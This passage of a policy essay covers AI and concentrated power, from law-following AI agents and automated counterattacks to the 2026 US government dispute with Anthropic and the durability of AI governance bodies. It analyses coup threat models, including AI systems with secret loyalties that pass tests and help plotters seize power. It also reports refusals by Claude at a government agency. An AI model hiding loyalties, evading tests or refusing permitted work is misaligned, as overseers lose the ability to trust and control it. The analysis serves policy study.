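He gives the example of a foreign probe of the American electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. A military AI system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack that officials approved in advance, and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the attack at 3:51, the president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from television.

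Secrecy was the only obstacle to checking the legal reasoning behind the 2001 surveillance programme. Once Jack Goldsmith could read John Yoo's secret memo, he could see where its argument failed. An AI system may leave no reasoning for a reviewer to check.

An AI system can, however, be easier to test than a human official. Engineers can run it on thousands of simulated attacks and record what it does. The counterattack in Rozenshtein's example also followed rules written in advance, which lawyers or a congressional committee could review before anyone used them. The outer box is therefore the bigger obstacle, because it determines whether anyone independent can test the system.

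### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

The main remedy is to build into AI agents a duty to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should obey their users only within the law, and they call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Law-following agents would also refuse to carry out lawful orders by unlawful means.

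O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could train them to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers this the proposal's central innovation, because the agents would have duties without the full rights of legal persons.

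The case is strongest for governments, because the threat of later punishment restrains them less than it restrains companies. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons, including officials' legal immunity and the possibility of a pardon. An AI agent also has no fear of prison or disgrace. Scholars at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, disagreed about whether lawsuits would be enough to control private companies' AI, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

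*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power. Such tests would be valuable but not conclusive, since a system with a secret loyalty might pass them.

### When a decree changes the law

Emergencies are the hardest case for law-following AI, because a decree can legalize overnight what used to be illegal. An obvious answer is for the system to obey a decree only as far as the constitution allows. Earlier emergencies show how well this might work.

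- *South Korea, 2024.* A law-following system could have refused to enforce Yoon's ban on the National Assembly's activities, because Article 77 does not let martial law restrict the legislature.
- *The United States, 2001.* The answer would have depended on whether the system accepted Yoo's memo, as the rest of the executive branch had to, or read FISA for itself and noticed the wartime clause he had left out.
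- *Germany, 1933.* A law-following police system would probably have carried out most arrests under the Reichstag Fire Decree, because Article 48 let the president suspend the right to personal liberty.

So the remedy can be no better than the law the system follows, and someone still has to decide what that law means. Forethought considers three ways to settle this. Developers could train the system to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, but those people might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. They could train it to predict what a court would decide, but in 1976 a system that accurately predicted India's Supreme Court would have kept detaining people. This approach would also let judges stage a coup. Or the system could rely on its own view of what is reasonable, but a clever lawyer might then persuade it to accept a loophole.

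As a compromise, Davidson suggests that the system predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. This would help against a court full of the leader's supporters, but somebody would have to train the system to recognise good faith. A related problem, raised at the Cambridge workshop, is whether an AI agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Judges have argued about this for generations, and each government might prefer a different answer.

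Schmitt would say, with some truth, that whoever writes the training instructions is now the sovereign. But these decisions would come years before a crisis, when nobody knows whom they will favour. A legislature could also debate them in public, which is not possible when a president declares martial law at night.

Davidson points out that AI systems would help plotters by doing nothing when the law is in dispute, even though that may seem the safest course. If a tenth of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to someone and the rest stood aside in any constitutional crisis, that tenth could be enough to seize power.

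A better approach may be a short list of acts that no decree can authorise. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human uprising to human soldiers. A government could add a ban on stopping legislators from meeting. The AI system would not have to decide whether an emergency existed or a decree was valid, and everyone would know the rule beforehand, in line with the coordination theory. The list would need exceptions, such as one for police arresting a legislator on a court's order, and a leader would then try to exploit those exceptions.

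Strict obedience to law also has a drawback. A law-following system might have refused to help Lincoln enlarge the army in 1861. Davidson was unsure what AI should do if California declared independence illegally but with broad public support. People now settle such questions as they arise, but an automated army would need instructions in advance.

All this assumes that governments will accept AI systems that can refuse them. The US government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use suggests that some will not.

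### Reasons AI might not make seizures of power easier

Armies may be slow to replace soldiers with machines. Rozenshtein reports that by October 2025 the FBI was using algorithms to assess calls to its tip line, a federal agency's systems were automatically blocking suspicious network connections, and an AI-controlled F-16 had fought human pilots in mock dogfights. None of these systems could take the place of soldiers surrounding a parliament. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to below $1, but robots still cannot match people at most physical tasks.

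AI is changing government offices faster than it is replacing soldiers. Rozenshtein reports that the US federal government's uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year. Presidents may be able to monitor and direct officials through AI well before they can replace soldiers with it, so the gradual loss of checks on the executive seems a nearer danger than a coup carried out by robots.

Competition between AI companies offers some protection too. Davidson thinks even two separate developers would help a great deal, because each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's system control a robot and give the other company's system the power to shut it down. These checks would work best against a company head trying to seize power. They would do much less to stop a president who could give orders to both companies or run a freely available model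 on government computers.

AI could also help the people who enforce limits on power. Few opposition parties or journalists would have time to study every decree that Orbán's government issued citing the war in Ukraine. An AI system could compare each decree with the stated emergency in minutes and list those unrelated to it. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI and more technical staff for Congress. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert several independent parties whenever someone asks for help with a coup, which would make even planning one risky.

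These tools help only people who can see the evidence and act on it. Hungary's decrees were public, but Fidesz controlled the parliament and the court that could have ended them. With only one member, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could use AI to search surveillance records for abuses, but it could not conduct official oversight.

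## The United States government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version with looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the government used its security powers against the company.

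The limits existed only in the contract. Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had it. Before the dispute, the department did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

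### From negotiation to blacklist

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also worried that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule them out. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

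On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening both to ban Claude as too dangerous to use and to compel its supply as too important to do without. Amodei replied publicly two days after the meeting that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

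At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Some agencies blocked Claude that evening.

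The formal designation is dated 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, had written the day before. As with the surveillance programme in 2001, officials acted first and wrote the justification later. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter about the designation the same day.

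### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depends on what the government demands, and he considers three possible demands.

With *priority access*, the government gets the same Claude on the same terms as before, but ahead of other customers. The act clearly allows this, and agencies use the power regularly. Priority access would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and objected to the terms.

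Under *changed terms*, the government would get the same model without the two contractual limits. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence needs. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper. The government could argue that only the contract changes, not the product. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, that Claude without them is therefore a product it doesn't offer, and that the act does not clearly require companies to supply such products. A regulation lets companies refuse orders for products they don't offer unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

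With *forced retraining*, Anthropic would have to remove restrictions it had trained into the model, which looks much more like making a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The precedent is imperfect because the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Retraining also raises an unsettled free speech question, because a court might treat training decisions as editorial choices. The major questions doctrine, which three justices had applied to Trump's tariffs five days before Rozenshtein wrote, would make it harder for the government to defend forcing either retraining or changed terms.

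A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and to ask a court to suspend it within days. But he pointed out that Hegseth could succeed without issuing an order if the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give way.

Hegseth chose the designation instead, but the act remains available. It was due to expire in September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft of a stopgap funding law, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the act among the laws covered. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Its funding runs out on 11 December, and the extension appears to end then too. Congress has renewed the act many times.

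The government has used other parts of the act for different purposes. In June Trump invoked it to let munitions makers cooperate on shortages during the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. In October the administration directed money under the act to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. A court that accepted so broad a meaning could easily apply it to military AI.

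### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 March, Anthropic sued over both designations in different courts because challenges under the newer statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | California case | Washington case |
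|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Court | Judge Lin, in a federal district court | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Government actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and one designation | The other designation |
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | A supplier may manipulate a system, whatever its motive |
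| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Result | Government lost on 27 August | Government won on 25 September |

Lin had temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the first designation on 26 March. By the time of her final judgment, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic because the company criticised the department in the press. Lin held that neither the constitution nor the statute allows sweeping penalties for criticism.

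She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252, which lets him keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems. It does not let him keep a company out of other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with that company on unrelated matters. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war.

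In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the designation. They argued that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and that a defence system built on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but thought its motives irrelevant under this statute.

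The facts in Lin's judgment weaken this argument. The refusals that the government cited in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department also tests every new model before using it. Even so, the majority's worry about future models was reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply changed versions. Tests might miss a restriction that a company deliberately hid, just as they might miss secret loyalties, though nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had hidden a restriction.

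Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the 2018 act to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She seems right about the incentive, because many suppliers restrict how customers use their products, and the majority's reading lets a secretary threaten them with a severe penalty during ordinary negotiations.

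Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different statutes, and neither court has to follow the other. A designation under section 3252 may require an adversary even if one under section 4713 does not. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision.

Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which look more like punishment than a department decision to stop buying one product. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe he was retaliating in one and only enforcing a contract term in the other.

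The litigation continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in force in early October with no further action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

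### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government holds that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A company's limits may also delay the military in an emergency. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception, which a commander under attack might not have time to do. Forethought's warning about the heads of AI companies also gives a government reason to be wary of letting suppliers decide what its weapons will do.

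Anthropic holds that a company may decline to supply what it believes is dangerous or unlawful. Its engineers know more than its customers do about how Claude fails. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" in practice permits whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees. Qwest would have found it much harder to refuse the NSA after 2001 if it had signed such a contract.

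These principles conflict less than both sides' language suggests. The department can buy from another company, and Anthropic can find other customers. Lin's judgment allows this, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal gave it no veto over military operations. The conflict would be real if only one company had a system the country badly needed. A government might then have a good case for compelling that company to provide it, though it would be better for Congress to define the need beforehand than for a secretary to do so during a contract dispute.

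Rozenshtein blames Congress for the dispute. He argues that Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Such rules would also bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's limits protect people only from surveillance that uses Claude.

OpenAI has adopted similar limits without losing the department's business. It says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a memo to his staff, Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater". Either the department objected to Anthropic more than to the limits, or OpenAI's terms give the government more freedom. Which is true depends largely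 on who decides, under OpenAI's contracts, whether a use breaks the rules.

### The cost of refusing

The government moved much faster than the courts, so Anthropic could win in court and still lose its military business. The ban came three days after Hegseth's threat. Anthropic waited another 27 days for its first court order, and Lin delayed that order by a week so that the government could appeal. She issued her final judgment exactly six months after Trump's post, when his phase-out period ended. Her first order also did not require the department to keep using Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026).

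Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed the amount. The company could afford the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, more than any other listing has raised. A small supplier that depended on defence contractors might have had to accept Hegseth's terms before any judge heard its case.

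The dispute hurt the government too. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that US forces still relied on Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In April the NSA and NASA began using Claude Mythos. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in Lin's account.

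In the tariff dispute, Trump looked for another statute after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic from the beginning, so Lin's judgment removed one designation and left the other in place. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government "only had to win once". If the D.C. Circuit reverses its position, Hegseth could still buy from other companies or return to the Defense Production Act.

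Other AI companies could have made that harder by insisting on the same limits. Instead they resembled the group that the ruler spares in Weingast's theory, and some stood to gain from taking over Anthropic's work. By late February several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work as well. Microsoft and some employees of OpenAI and Google did support Anthropic in court, but they risked much less by filing briefs than a company would by refusing a contract.

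Anthropic's limits have survived in the sense that the company has not removed them. It is unknown whether they ever restrained the military, because Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude. No one has tested whether the limits would survive an order under the Defense Production Act.

This dispute is also a poor guide to future ones because the company was rich and the government was unusually outspoken. Lin relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Hegseth to establish retaliation. A more careful secretary could have let the contract expire without comment, and Anthropic would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

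## How durable the rules of AI governance bodies are

When the Defense Department rejected Anthropic's contract terms, Anthropic could turn only to the courts. Other limits on AI are backed by a standing *AI governance body*, meaning a board, trust, regulator, safety institute or auditor charged with overseeing those who develop or use AI. Four questions help to judge how well such a body's rules would survive someone determined to escape them: who can change the rules, what suspends them in an emergency, who can remove the body's members, and who can enforce its decisions.

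Each question comes from an earlier failure: Hungary's rewritten court rules, the dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the Peruvian army's disregard of Congress in 1992, and the suspension of rights in Weimar Germany.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. From 2019 its board also controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which raised money and built the models. The directors had a duty to pursue the mission of making AI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote. The directors chose their own successors, wrote their own bylaws and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

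On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

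Nobody had broken or changed a rule. A law firm later found that OpenAI's directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors could have let the staff leave, and one of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that destroying the company might be consistent with its mission. But to steer the company, the board needed people to run it.

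The directors also gave little explanation for firing Altman. OpenAI's staff saw a successful chief executive lose his job and knew of no obvious breach that would have turned them against him. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had kept information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. If the directors had made a charge that specific on the day they fired him, it might have divided the staff, but by 2024 the board's membership had changed.

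The employees may well have been right about Altman, but the board's power to dismiss him still depended on their cooperation. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its staff would have much less power to overrule a board or to stop a chief executive.

### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities and could have sued to block the change.

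OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions.

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
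- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to how it governs itself.

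These conditions give OpenAI's rules enforcers whom neither its staff nor its investors can replace, since voters elect both attorneys general, and this is an improvement on 2023. The main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they removed the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves. The attorneys general required only two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange this. A breach may also go unchallenged if an attorney general loses interest or is voted out.

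### Anthropic's trust and the vote that can alter it

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust holds a special class of stock whose main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and that number is designed to grow to a majority. The company must also notify the trustees before it makes certain major decisions. The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

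The trustees and the company must normally both agree to change the trust. But under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, much like the majorities in Ackerman's scheme. Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to change it if it went badly. That is reasonable, because five unelected people could also misjudge what humanity needs.

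The failsafe lets a large enough supermajority of investors abolish the trust meant to restrain them. Anthropic did not give the percentages required when it described the trust in 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued the following year that without those figures outsiders could not rule out that the trust was powerless. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may have made a supermajority harder to assemble by spreading shares among more owners, but this depends on how many votes the founders and large investors kept.

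Only Anthropic and some of its long-term stockholders can sue to enforce its trust agreement. If both wanted to ignore it, no outside official could intervene as the attorneys general can at OpenAI. The trustees could dismiss the directors they had elected, and the replacements could dismiss the chief executive. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff would accept this more readily than OpenAI's did.

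### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. In May 2025 Anthropic revised it in ways that outside observers thought weakened it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that no external body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences.

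A more thorough rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. There is no public evidence that one caused the other. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

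Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had been harder than expected, and that governments had not produced the rules it had hoped for.

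Critics replied that competition was the main reason to have such a pledge, and that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Rost adds that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

A lone pause may be pointless, like one group's resistance in the two-group coordination example. But a clear public pledge to pause gives others a reason to expect that they would not be pausing alone. Dropping the pledge makes a joint pause less likely, even if keeping it would not have been enough to cause one.

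The exceptions to the pledge had been widening for years. The 2023 policy had an emergency clause that let Anthropic loosen the restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic promised to do this only in consultation with governments. In 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 it has been able to continue development if it lacks a significant lead, which is normal in a competitive industry. In each version, Anthropic judges whether the condition is met.

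### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

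The AI safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It provides for no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company picks and pays its own auditor. The text allows only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)).

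President Biden had obtained similar promises in 2023. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only a handful publicly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The promises had some value, since some companies had published progress reports and done more adversarial testing, though they might have done this anyway.

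As a follow-up to the new accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It told AI companies to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its four leaders, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so Anthropic has reason to doubt that the force would judge its compliance impartially.

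On 3 December the force met the companies and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January which companies have an auditor.

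The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue over deceptive statements to consumers, might also act against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the force's leaders. But the FTC would be punishing the company for lying about its safeguards, so a company that openly left the accord would probably face no penalty.

The durability of these rules depends largely on how independent the boards are. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal unrelated to model safety, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board directly. An Nvidia board committee now has to oversee commitments made to Trump.

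### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most demanding AI law in force. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

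Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public agency or a private company operates them. Governments insisted on this partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act therefore doesn't apply to an intelligence service that screens a whole population with a system used only for national security, although it does apply to a company that screens job applicants. National constitutions and surveillance laws still bind the intelligence service, but the American experience after 2001 exposed weaknesses in those kinds of limits.

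Article 46 of the EU AI Act has an emergency rule for high-risk systems, which are those used in areas such as policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. In urgent cases of public security or an imminent threat to life, police may start using such a system before a regulator has authorised it. They must then request authorisation without undue delay, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This is much better than most emergency clauses because it covers the data left over when the emergency power ends, but it still depends on a national regulator being willing to refuse the police.

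Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. According to a study that Rost cites, 14 of the 27 member states had also missed the deadline for naming a national authority.

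A postponed duty, like the preventive detention clause in India's 44th Amendment, stays on the statute book but protects nobody until it takes effect. The European delay is less worrying because it has fixed end dates and the European Parliament and member states had to vote for it in public, though they could vote for another delay.

The Commission's independence is also limited. The AI Office is one of its departments, so the people who decide whether to fine an American developer also negotiate with Washington over trade. The analyst Anton Leicht thinks enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months.

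### State laws and the attempts to override them

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and to remove a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois, unlike New York, requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. If other states accept only validated auditors, companies will have less freedom to choose a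 lenient one.

State legislatures can amend these laws by simple majority, but the greater threat has come from the federal government. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these steps.

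In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. EPIC is broadly right about the president, since an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute. A valid federal regulation can override one, but only if Congress has given the agency that authority.

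However, legal threats can work before a court rules. After the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any ruling, with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Industry had complained about the law since 2024, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason for the change.

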